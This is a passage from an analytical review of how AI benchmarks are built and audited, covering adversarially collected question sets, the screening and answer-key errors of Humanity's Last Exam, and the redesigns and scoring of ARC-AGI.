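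After training on SQuAD and all three new sets, BERT and RoBERTa each scored lower than the other on the questions written against it. RoBERTa led by 55.1% to 52.1% on the questions written against BERT, and BERT led by 43.0% to 41.6% on those written against RoBERTa. These gaps are small compared with the 19 to 33 points by which both models fell short of their scores on ordinary questions. In this experiment, writing questions against a model mostly made the test harder for both models and only slightly unfair to the targeted one, though that would still be enough to reverse the order of two close competitors.

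The questions were harder for people too. People scored 78.5% on the questions written against BiDAF and 73.7% on those written against RoBERTa, on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. The researchers had already discarded questions that none of three other people could answer.

### Intention and selection in a randomised study

Trying to fool a model may change the questions people write, and keeping only the questions that succeed changes the set again. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) helps to separate the two effects. The researchers randomly assigned online workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool another model, ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All the groups used the same passages and received the same basic pay, but workers in the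 first two groups also earned a bonus for each question that fooled their model.

These experiments mainly tested whether adversarial questions make better training data. Models trained on them usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on a broad set of outside tests. For example, BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets after training on the ordinary questions than after training on those collected against it. These results don't establish what makes a good test, because a set of questions can be useful for testing even if it is poor training data.

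One of their comparisons comes closer. They took RoBERTa, which was not an adversary in this study, trained it on the ordinary questions, and tested it on three sets with the same number of questions from each passage:

| Test questions | RoBERTa's exact-match score |
|---|---|
| Written with no model involved | 74.4% |
| Written to fool BERT, random selection | 67.0% |
| Written to fool BERT, successful ones only | 42.9% |

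Workers' attempts to fool BERT lowered a different model's score by about 7 points, and keeping only the successful attempts lowered it by another 24. Selection therefore caused most of the drop, even though this model was not the target. Some of the extra difficulty may come from errors in the answer key, since validators checked only about a fifth of the questions and a question with a wrong answer in the key is more likely to count as having fooled the model.

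Both steps also changed the content of the questions. Each validation set had 1,130 questions, and the number beginning with "when" was 148 in the ordinary set, 103 in the random selection of adversarial questions, and 50 in the set of successful ones. Kaushik and colleagues think BERT was good at finding dates and that workers stopped asking about dates once they noticed this. Testers who want harder questions could ask writers to compete against a model and then keep a random sample of all the valid questions. Judging by these figures, scores would drop much less and the content would change less than if testers kept only the successful questions, though neither effect would disappear.

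### The dispute over moving targets

*Dynabench* (2021) argued for regularly collecting questions written against models. Its team, which included some of the people behind the earlier writing experiments, observed that models were passing estimates of human performance within a few years of a benchmark's release. They built an online platform where people write questions against current models over many rounds, and expected this to advance the field faster than fixed tests. Nie and colleagues had similarly argued that if models master one round, testers can always collect another.

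Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, accept most of the complaints about fixed tests but reject the remedy of collecting examples that current models fail, which they argue is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A new model can top the leaderboard by making different mistakes from the adversary (the model used to select the examples) rather than fewer mistakes, and developers could do this deliberately by avoiding the adversary's training data. The resulting benchmark can also leave out skills that the task requires but the adversary has mastered, so a later model could lose one of those skills without any effect on its score.

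Bowman, who also worked on Phang's experiments, and Dahl would rather have tests that represent the whole task, with carefully checked labels. Such tests would have to be very large to detect small improvements in strong models. A rise from 80% to 81% removes a twentieth of a model's errors, and so does a rise from 98% to 98.1%, but Bowman and Dahl say detecting the second takes about a hundred times as many items. Few test makers can produce that many, which is probably the best practical argument for concentrating on difficult items.

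They do see a use for competitions in which people try to fool each of several systems and testers compare how hard each one was to fool. The result is a success rate over all valid attempts, and no single model determines which questions the others face. Nie and colleagues reported rates of this kind when they gave the rate of confirmed errors for each round. As they note, the comparison holds only if the writers are equally good and the passages equally difficult.

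### Later checks on larger language models

According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), even the largest language models tested, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, did not score above 70% on *Adversarial NLI* five years after its release. Those models are now well behind the leading systems.

The same study also marked models on MNLI items that 100 people had labelled, using the majority view instead of the original label. The average score rose by more than five points, so some answers originally marked wrong were ones that most people would give. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) agrees with an earlier finding that models' apparent errors on such tasks mostly concern items that people may also disagree on, and adds that experts can disagree even about mathematical texts.

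Newer evidence on rankings is more limited. Ovcharov's finding about models that resemble Haiku fits Phang's results, but it comes from a single adversary. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared models from the same families as its filters against models from other families. The filter families included Claude and GPT, which scored highly anyway, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of filtering. Only one exact model version was both a filter and a test taker.

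### Questions that are hard for models but not for people

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, use people's answers to help tell difficult questions from ones with a wrong answer key. Their measure, AdvScore, starts with a two-parameter item response model fitted to the answers of people and AI models together. For each item, it calculates

AdvScore = m(1 + k) / (1 + u)

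The margin m is a skilled person's chance of answering correctly minus a skilled model's chance, where "skilled" means above the average of their own group. The bonus k simplifies to 1 − e^(−α), where α is the item's discrimination. The discount u measures how much the chances of a correct answer vary among the most skilled people.

Suppose skilled people have an 80% chance of answering an item correctly and skilled models have a 50% chance, with k = 0.9 and u = 0.1. The item scores 0.3 × 1.9/1.1, or about 0.52. If the answer key is wrong, people will usually miss the item too, so the margin between people and models will be close to zero, and so will the score. If models are more likely than people to answer correctly, the score is negative.

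Sung and colleagues intended u to penalise ambiguous items, but their definition will often miss them. When skill doesn't help with an item, α is close to zero and the fitted model gives all the experts nearly the same chance of answering correctly, so u is close to zero too. The margin, not u, keeps such an item from scoring well, because the fitted chances of people and models are nearly equal.

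The researchers applied AdvScore to four question sets, using answers from ten models up to GPT-4 and Llama 3. Their own set, AdvQA, scored 0.31. TrickMe, an older set that trivia enthusiasts had written against models, scored 0.13. FM2 and Bamboogle, both below zero since 2022, scored −0.07 and −0.21, meaning they were now easier for skilled models than for skilled people. AdvQA's lead is not very surprising, since experienced trivia writers produced its 182 questions and the researchers gave prizes to those whose questions had the highest AdvScores.

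AdvScore works best when people can do the task and models can't yet. On a set of research-level science questions, leading models may beat nearly everyone, and almost every item would then score below zero. The set could still rank the models very well.

### Comparing scores at each level of difficulty

*Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, by Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, proposes plotting a model's accuracy separately at each level of difficulty, because an average score depends on the mix of easy and hard items. The paper estimates an item's difficulty from the average error of many earlier models. Testers who know how common each level was in the original test can use the curve to calculate what the model would have scored on that test.

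Suppose an arithmetic test has 800 easy sums and 200 hard ones, and a model gets 95% of the easy sums and 50% of the hard ones right, for a score of 86%. If a refresh reverses the proportions, the model scores 59%, but weighting its two rates by the original proportions still gives 86%.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues' method worked well in their experiments with small image classifiers. One network scored 69.1% on a harder version of CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. From its results at each difficulty level, they estimated that it would score 76.4% on the original distribution, and it scored 76.7%. The estimates were worse when they changed the mix of categories as well as the difficulty. For a simple network on pictures of clothing, they estimated 78.8%, but it scored 75.0%.

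Difficulty curves can correct for a harder test only if its hard items are a fair sample of the hard items in the old one. They are not a fair sample if testers chose them because the model got them wrong. Suppose the model would get half of all hard sums right, but gets only 10% of the new ones right because they were chosen this way. It scores 27% on the new test, and reweighting raises that to 78%, still 8 points below the correct 86%.

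### Swapping the filter in 2026

Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian (2026), in *DRBENCHER*, changed the filter on a benchmark for much newer models. Their software generates questions that require a model to identify something from clues, look up its properties and do a calculation, such as working out the population density of a city that the question doesn't name. gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, both writes the questions and serves as the adversary. It tries each question first from memory and then with a browser and other tools, and the software discards the questions the model can solve.

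To check whether the result depended on gpt-oss-120b, Lee and colleagues kept the question writing the same and repeated the filtering with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The original filter left 113 questions that gpt-oss-120b had failed, and the Llama filter left 193. The two sets shared 89 questions, which is 78.8% of the original set but only 46% of the Llama set. Lee and colleagues conclude that the filter model sets the level of difficulty without determining which questions are valid. They note that the official answers to all 89 shared questions matched, but this was almost guaranteed because the software computes those answers before any filtering.

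The 78.8% overlap is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If the Llama filter kept 79% of all the candidate questions, two models with unrelated failures would produce about the same overlap. Even a large overlap wouldn't show that models rank in the same order on both sets, since the questions that differ may be the ones on which a particular model does badly. Phang's design allows the rankings to be compared because every model takes every filtered test.

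Lee and colleagues tested six models on the questions that survived the original filter and human checking, sensibly leaving out the filter model, gpt-oss-120b. From their results, GPT-5.2 averaged about 11% and Llama 4 Maverick about 18%, even though Maverick is eight months older and GPT-5.2 was better at identifying what the questions were about. GPT-5.2 comes from the same developer as the filter model, so the gap could be the kind of family penalty that Phang and colleagues found. It could also have another cause, such as how much obscure data each model has memorised.

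The older experiments can't show how large such a penalty would be today, because they trained every model specifically for the task. Leading models now usually take benchmarks without such training, and some benchmark makers screen questions against a panel of models, as with the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam. Giving the six models the questions that remained after the Llama filter would test for the penalty more directly. If GPT-5.2 moved up and Llama 4 Maverick moved down, the choice of filter would be the likely reason.

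## Question sets screened against leading models, and their wrong answers

Lee and colleagues screened their questions against a single model. Humanity's Last Exam used up to six models from three companies and mostly kept questions that all of them got wrong. The exam covers more than a hundred academic subjects at expert level, and each question has a short answer that software can mark. Several groups have since checked the official answers, so the exam also shows how strict screening affects a modern answer key.

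### How questions got into the exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, first released *Humanity's Last Exam* with 3,000 questions, and later revisions cut it to 2,500. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and contributors (2026) describe how they chose the questions in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The submission system tested each question on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also tested questions without an image on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed.

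Question writers made more than 70,000 attempts and produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. Expert reviewers narrowed these to about 6,000 candidates. After a final round of approval, the exam's makers published 2,500 and kept others in a private set. Writers had good reasons to keep trying, since the best 50 questions earned $5,000 each, the next 500 earned $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the makers encouraged the writer to change the question, for instance by changing the number of answer choices. The exam therefore combines filtering out questions that models can answer with writing questions to make them fail.

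On the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The makers had used all four to screen the questions, so the models were bound to score low, and the makers acknowledge that the scores are "partially by design". The models still scored above zero because they can answer differently on a fresh attempt and because 24% of the questions are multiple-choice. Those questions have at least five options, so blind guessing could earn up to 4.8% of all the marks. Three of the four models scored less than that, and the makers rightly warn against reading progress into small changes near zero.

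DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the screening, scored 8.5% on the questions without images, about the same as o1. So the questions were also hard for at least one model outside the screening. But the scores don't measure how far models were behind experts on academic questions in general, because the exam left out the roughly four-fifths of attempted questions that models could answer.

Screening also makes it harder to interpret the exam's other main finding, that the models were badly overconfident. Suppose a model is 80% confident about each of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, which is perfect calibration. If testers keep only the 200 questions it missed, and it makes the same mistakes again, it will be 80% confident and wrong every time. Calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and the first five models had errors of 73% to 89%. Some of that was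 probably real overconfidence, but a well-calibrated model could also have had a large error on this exam.

### From 8% to 74%

Scores have risen quickly since then. In the table below, the April 2025 figure comes from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), and the 55.5% figure comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Anthropic reported the 74.2% figure when it announced Claude Fable 5.2.

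| Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | All 2,500 questions |
| April 2025 | Leader on Scale AI's list | 18.6% | Questions without images |
| Later in 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | All 2,500 questions |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | 2,158 questions without images |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | With tools |

These scores aren't all directly comparable. A model with tools may be able to look things up or run calculations, so some of the last 19 points may come from the tools rather than the model. The makers used search versions of GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar to identify and remove questions that were easy to find with a web search, but today's models are much better at searching.

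The questions and answers have also been public since 2025, so developers may have trained later models on them, deliberately or not. The makers list models released after the exam separately for this reason. They can also use their private set to test for memorisation, since a model that has only memorised the public answers should do worse on it. They can't use it to measure the effects of the screening if its questions were screened in the same way.

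Part of the rise could also come from the screening penalty shrinking as models become less like the six used to screen the questions. DeepSeek-R1's score suggests that this effect was small at the start. A rise from 8% to more than 50% is hard to explain without a large improvement in the kind of knowledge and reasoning that the exam tests. But the improvement could be uneven across subjects. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, so a model that went from 8% to full marks in mathematics and improved at nothing else would gain 38 points.

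The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI said that high accuracy on the exam would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest an ability to do research independently. A model that scores 74% would probably score higher on an ordinary sample of expert academic questions, since this exam contains only questions that earlier models missed.

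### Audits of the official answers

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, tested its agents on the exam's biology and chemistry questions. It then reported in 2025 that 29% of the text-only questions in those subjects had answers that conflicted directly with peer-reviewed research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI-backed analysis, then released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

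FutureHouse gave a 95% margin of 3.7 percentage points, which looks too narrow. A random sample would need nearly 600 questions to be that precise, and even the original 3,000-question exam probably had fewer than that in biology and chemistry. The margin matches one standard error for a sample of 150, and the 95% range for a sample of that size would be roughly 22% to 36%.

Commenting on the review in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, Metacelsus complained that question writers had aimed for "gotchas". One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, so a chemist who answered "radon" would be marked wrong. Oganesson is an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms, each lasting about a millisecond, and theorists expect it would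 be a solid at room temperature.

The makers had audited the questions twice themselves before the release, checking 200 each time. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve the questions in full, and organisers, authors and auditors discussed any suspected errors until they agreed. After the first audit, the makers removed or revised questions with problems similar to those found. After the second, they estimated that experts would disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public set. If that estimate rests on 200 questions, its 95% margin of error is about five percentage points.

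In reply to FutureHouse, the makers said a further review of biology, chemistry and health questions found disagreement on about 18%. The figure rose to 25% when one reviewer's objection was enough to count a question as disputed. They argue that a single reviewer can easily miss an old paper or a basic concept that supports the answer, and that some questions draw on unpublished laboratory experience. They also say some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

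The reply explains much of the disagreement, since 25% is within the likely sampling error of FutureHouse's 29%. But requiring a consensus that includes the question's author could understate the error rate, because authors have a reason to defend their questions. Outsiders also can't check an answer that rests on unpublished experience, even if it is correct. The true rate of faulty answers in biology and chemistry is probably between 18% and 29%. Even 18% is high for a test that companies use to compare models whose scores are a few points apart.

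Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba checked all 2,500 exam questions for *HLE-Verified* (2026). Outside experts judged each question and answer, several leading models made eight attempts at each question, and an internal team made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions (27%) unchanged. Two independent teams of experts proposed repairs for others, and 1,143 repaired questions passed a second check. The remaining 689 are still "uncertain".

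The 73% may include questions whose official answers were right. Ten of the 19 kinds of defect on Zhai and colleagues' list concern the question writer's solution, which doesn't affect the marking, and "uncertain" can mean only that settling it would take a rarer specialist. The change in scores is a better guide. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. If both scores cover the same questions and all of the gain came from the corrected ones, those would make up about a quarter of the total.

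Zhai and colleagues' method may have favoured the models slightly. Strong disagreement between the models and the official answer drew reviewers' attention to a question, so reviewers were more likely to leave an error in place when the models had made the same mistake as the question's author.

These estimates also affect how to interpret the 74.2% score. If 15.4% of the official answers are wrong and a model never matches them, it can score at most 84.6%, so a score of 74.2% means it got 88% of the sound questions right. If a quarter are wrong, the maximum is 75% and the model got almost all of the sound questions right. A score well above the maximum would be suspicious, because a model that matched hundreds of wrong answers would probably have seen the answer key.

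The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since produced HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version cleaned and refined with help from research communities. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as half reasoning and half knowledge. Images appear in 272 of its questions (27%), compared with about 14% of those in the full exam. Models that can't read images still have to answer all 1,000 questions, so the larger share with images puts them at a greater disadvantage. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in October 2026. Because the makers changed the mix of questions and corrected the answers at the same time, comparing that score with an older one can't show how much of the difference came from the corrections.

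### Where the wrong answers came from

When an author makes an honest mistake in the answer key, the leading models will usually all give a different answer, which looks to the author like proof that the question is hard. Reviewers were then supposed to catch the mistake, but the test's makers did not expect them to verify each solution in full, and The Decoder reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question.

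About 19% of attempts passed the models' check. If 95% of questions with wrong answers passed it, then by the answer-key formula the check raised their share about fivefold. The makers' estimate of 15.4% would then mean that only about 3% of the original attempts had wrong answers, and FutureHouse's 29% would mean about 6%. The true starting rate was probably higher, since the later reviews must have removed some errors. The calculation is also rough because many of the 70,000 attempts may have been drafts of the same question. Still, an ordinary rate of human error would have been enough to produce what the auditors found.

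The errors were there before the screening, which concentrated them. The prizes may have added more. FutureHouse blamed the incentives used to build the exam, and question writers who win money by beating models have a reason to try trick questions and obscure claims. An audit of a random sample of all the original attempts, including those the models answered correctly, would help separate the two effects. An error rate of about 3% would mean that ordinary mistakes and the screening were enough to explain the audits' findings, while a much higher rate would suggest that the question writers had introduced additional errors.

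A new competition offers similar rewards for much simpler questions. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail. One question asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Almost anyone can check answers like this, so wrong ones should be easier to catch than in the expert exam. A narrow choice of topics is a bigger risk. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the models' wrong answers on the existing questions involved visual perception, so contestants will probably submit many questions about pictures.

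### Looser screens

For SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions published in 2024, OpenAI used a looser rule. Question writers saw four answers to each question, mostly from versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question if at least one was wrong. A model with a 90% chance of answering correctly will get at least one of four attempts wrong 34% of the time, so many fairly easy questions get through, and errors in the answer key make up a smaller share of the set. OpenAI estimated the set's error rate at about 3%. Researchers at Google still found incorrect labels, redundant questions and an uneven mix of topics, and in 2025 they released a cleaned set of 1,000 questions called SimpleQA Verified.

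Testers can also remove only the questions that every leading model gets right. Artificial Analysis did this with CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems. It dropped the 30 that each of seven leading models had solved in all five attempts and kept the other 40. On the recorded answers, this can't change the order of the seven models, because they all had full marks on the dropped problems. The share of problems with wrong official answers grows by a factor of at most 1.75, compared with about five under the rough estimate for Humanity's Last Exam.

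The rule can still be unfair to the seven when testers compare them with other models. Suppose one of the seven solves all 30 of the easier problems and 18 of the other 40, while a model outside the seven solves 24 and 20. The first model leads by 69% to 63% on the full set but trails by 45% to 50% on the hard subset, which leaves out the six easier problems that the outside model missed. Unlike most makers of screened tests, Artificial Analysis runs all 70 problems and also reports results for the full set, so readers can check whether the cut has changed a comparison.

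### Screening with models outside the ranking

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, screened questions with different models from the ones they ranked. One of their four tests, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 factual questions that models must answer from memory. The researchers started with topics that interest many users, picked the least common of these, and checked that Wikipedia supported each answer. They kept questions that were challenging for a suite of open-source models. They then ranked 15 commercial models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose scores ranged from 16% to 76%. These scores separate models much better than the first scores on Humanity's Last Exam did.

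This design removes the direct penalty for being the adversary, but a model can still be penalized for resembling one. Two commercial models that know equally many facts can score differently if one shares more of the open-source models' gaps.

All of these models learn largely from the same public text, and some facts are obscure enough for every model to miss. Gaps that every ranked model shares lower all the scores but don't change the order, so the unfairness may be small. The obvious danger is screening with a model closely related to a ranked one. This can happen even when every screening model is open, because Google publishes open versions of its technology under the name Gemma and OpenAI has released gpt-oss. An open model trained on a commercial model's answers could also learn its mistakes.

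We can't tell from the published scores whether this happened. Claude 4.5 Opus trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro by 33 points on FACTS Parametric but led it by 9 on the FACTS test that allows web searches. Gemini may have memorised more facts, Claude may decline to answer more often, or the screening may have kept more of the questions that Claude gets wrong. Cheng and colleagues could test the last explanation by giving the ranked models a sample of the questions that the open-source models had answered correctly. If some models' scores fell far more than others' between that sample and the final test, the choice of screening models would be a likely reason.

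### Finding faulty questions from patterns of answers

Checking thousands of expert answers by hand is expensive, so Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong at Stanford used statistics to find questions that might be flawed. According to Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), they flagged questions that unusually many models got wrong, and a language model then assessed which ones people should review. Across nine popular benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had demonstrable flaws. Reviewers would therefore waste little time on sound questions, but the figure doesn't show how many flawed ones the method missed.

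A standard check for faulty questions compares models' results on each question with their total scores. On a sound question, models with high totals should do better than models with low totals. Suppose ten models take an arithmetic test in which the official answer to one sum is wrong. The five best models calculate the sum correctly and lose the mark, while two of the five weakest make the same mistake as the test maker and gain it. Only models with low totals are marked correct on that question, so the check flags it without anyone having to work out the sum.

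Faulty marking can change a ranking substantially. In one of the Stanford examples, a benchmark's software accepted "$5" but rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". In another, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second from the top after the researchers revised the benchmark. A small share of bad questions can cause a jump like that if the models' scores are close. Suppose 50 of 1,000 official answers are wrong. Model A answers 940 of the sound questions correctly and matches none of the wrong answers, so it scores 94.0%. Model B answers 920 of the sound questions correctly but matches 25 of the wrong answers, so it scores 94.5%. If the testers delete the 50 bad questions, A leads by 98.9% to 96.8%, and models with scores in between could also change rank.

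This kind of check works poorly on a newly screened test, where wrong official answers are most common. If every model fails a question, the check can't compare strong models with weak ones, and a wrong official answer looks the same as a very hard question. The method becomes useful once models start answering correctly, as they now do on Humanity's Last Exam. It also needs many answers to each question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* is a table of results for 19 models on 1,792 of the exam's questions, with 39% of the cells filled in, or about seven answers per question. With seven models, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than 0.75, positive or negative, about one time in twenty, or around 90 false alarms across 1,792 questions.

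Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or the official answer. If several unrelated models are nearly certain of the same "wrong" answer, it is worth checking the official one. But a sound question can produce the same pattern when it exposes a misconception the models share, or when it needs a skill that the rest of the test doesn't, such as reading a cluttered chart. If testers automatically deleted every flagged question, they would also remove some that reveal the real weaknesses the screening was meant to find.

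## ARC-AGI and a hiring test, redesigned after AI passed them

Humanity's Last Exam was meant to contain questions that only experts could answer, while ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, is meant to contain tasks that ordinary people can do and AI can't. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the tests' makers define as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which has released two more versions as AI models improved. Anthropic has also twice rewritten a test for job applicants, because its own models did as well as nearly all the applicants.

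### Grid puzzles and brute force

An ARC-AGI-1 task usually starts with two to five worked examples, each a pair of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, such as by moving every object to the bottom. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. This requires no language or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry. Every task has its own rule, so nobody should be able to prepare for a particular one. Two people who tried the hidden tasks used in contests scored 97% and 98%.

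AI did badly for years. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored 20% with a program that searched through combinations of simple grid operations. Chollet noted that OpenAI's language models went only from 0% to 5% in the four years between GPT-3 and GPT-4o (quoted in Willison, 2024). In late 2024 the prizewinning contest entry reached 53.5%. Soon afterwards, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000.

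By then the makers knew the test had flaws. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2020 entries together solved 49% of the hidden tasks, mostly by brute-force search. Entrants could therefore solve nearly half the tasks with computing power instead of the kind of reasoning the makers wanted to measure. The contests had also reused the same 100 hidden tasks for years and given entrants about 10,000 scores on them. Entrants could learn a little from each score about which changes helped, and so slowly adapt their programs to those tasks. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the series, adds that most of the tasks needed only one or two steps of reasoning.

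### New puzzles for reasoning models

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with the same format. According to ARC Prize (2025), the foundation removed every task a program had solved in the 2020 contest and wrote new tasks around weaknesses it had found in reasoning models. In one new task, a key made of coloured rectangles with holes shows which colour to give each shape with the same number of holes. In another, the test-taker has to stack shapes on the left or the right depending on the colour of an outline.

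Removing the tasks that could be solved by search stops the test from giving credit for a shortcut. Writing tasks around models' weaknesses is closer to an adversarial refresh, although Chollet and colleagues describe no rule for dropping individual tasks that a model solved.

| Taker | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2020 contest | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Winner of the 2024 contest | 56.0% | 2.5% |
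| o3, public release at medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| Average person | 64.2% | 60% |

The loss of the searchable tasks explains only part of the drop. Suppose 49% of the tasks that the o3 preview took were searchable and it solved all of them. To score 76% overall, it must also have solved 27 of every 51 remaining tasks, so its score without the searchable tasks would have been about 53%. ARC Prize estimated that it would get only 4% on ARC-AGI-2, so the new tasks must account for most of the drop. This calculation is rough because the 49% comes from a different set of hidden tasks.

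The new tasks were harder for people too. The foundation's technical report on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives people's average time per task as about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds for ARC-AGI-2. The similar human averages in the table come from different studies, so they don't show that the two versions were equally easy.

AI then caught up faster than before. The winning entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%. Commercial models, which can use far more computing power than contest entries, did better. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, reports scores of 52.9% for GPT-5.2 and, later, 85% for Google's Gemini Deep Think. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% to win the contest that ended in December 2026, and that three other teams passed 85%.

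### Games without instructions

The foundation changed the format for ARC-AGI-3, which it released on 25 March 2026. The test is 135 small video games, each played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Test-takers can press a few keys or click on a cell, but they get no instructions and aren't told how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. Only 25 games are public. The private ones are harder and deliberately different, so practice on the public games should help less.

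Completing a level isn't enough for full marks, because the score also depends on the number of actions taken. If a typical person needs h actions and the AI takes a, the AI's score for the level is

(h / a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes four times as many gets about 6%. A cap slightly above 100% limits how much an AI can gain from finishing one level in unusually few actions. Only moves in the game count as actions, so time spent thinking between moves doesn't affect the score. The testers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as a person on a level.

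Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. Suppose people need 20 actions for each level, and an AI completes the first three in 20, 40 and 40 actions before getting stuck. Its score for the game is (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 25%)/15, or 15%. A person of typical speed who got stuck at the same point would score 40%. The overall score is the average across games.

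The foundation first set h to the performance of the second-best person on each level. In April 2026 it switched to the median of the people who completed the level, because one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. This change and a higher cap together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

### The human score of 100%

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the first results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two figures measure different things. About ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The 100% means that every game in the test met this rule, not that any one person completed them all.

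ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games. People played them 342 times and completed every level of the game 145 times, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed another. The private games are harder, so their completion rate is probably lower. People who didn't complete a game would still have earned partial credit for the levels they finished, so 42% isn't the average human score on the scale used for AI, but it is a better guide to typical performance than 100%.

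A panel of ordinary players can easily reach 100% under this rule. If ten people each have a 50% chance of completing any game, at least two of them will complete about 99% of the games. Some games that very few people can finish will also pass. A game that only one person in ten can complete has a 26% chance of passing with ten testers. The designers could also revise a game that failed and test it again.

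The foundation used a similar rule for ARC-AGI-2, excluding tasks as too challenging if fewer than two people solved them (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). The forum post estimates from the published charts that the average person solved at most 53% of the hidden tasks used to compare commercial models. By that estimate, GPT-5.2 had roughly matched the average tester while the leaderboard still showed humans at 100%. Some testers may have skipped hard tasks, because they had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved.

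The *ARC-AGI-3* report gives no rule for rejecting a game because a leading model could complete it. Its other rules exclude games that are too similar to each other and games that random play would beat more than once in 10,000 tries, though some opening levels are exempt from the second rule. No particular model should therefore be directly penalized, as GPT-4o and o1 were on Humanity's Last Exam.

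AI results did influence the design, though. The foundation released three games early and ran a contest. The best entry scored 12.58%, using a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) concluded that some games were too easy to beat by random search and said later ones would be more resistant. Outside teams also tested AI agents on the games before the launch. So the designers knew what kinds of game were hard for AI, even if they didn't filter individual games against a model.

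### 62.7% or 99.9%

A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and may use during a test. The standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 lets a model keep the notes it writes in its replies from one turn to the next, but not its hidden reasoning. Some developers' systems can keep that reasoning too, and can condense a long history so that it fits in the model's memory. ARC Prize calls a harness that uses these features a provider adapter.

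| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The dispute began in July, when OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness had held GPT-5.6 Sol back. The 38.3% is OpenAI's own result. It is nearly five times 7.8%, not three times as the title says, so the two figures probably don't cover the same games.

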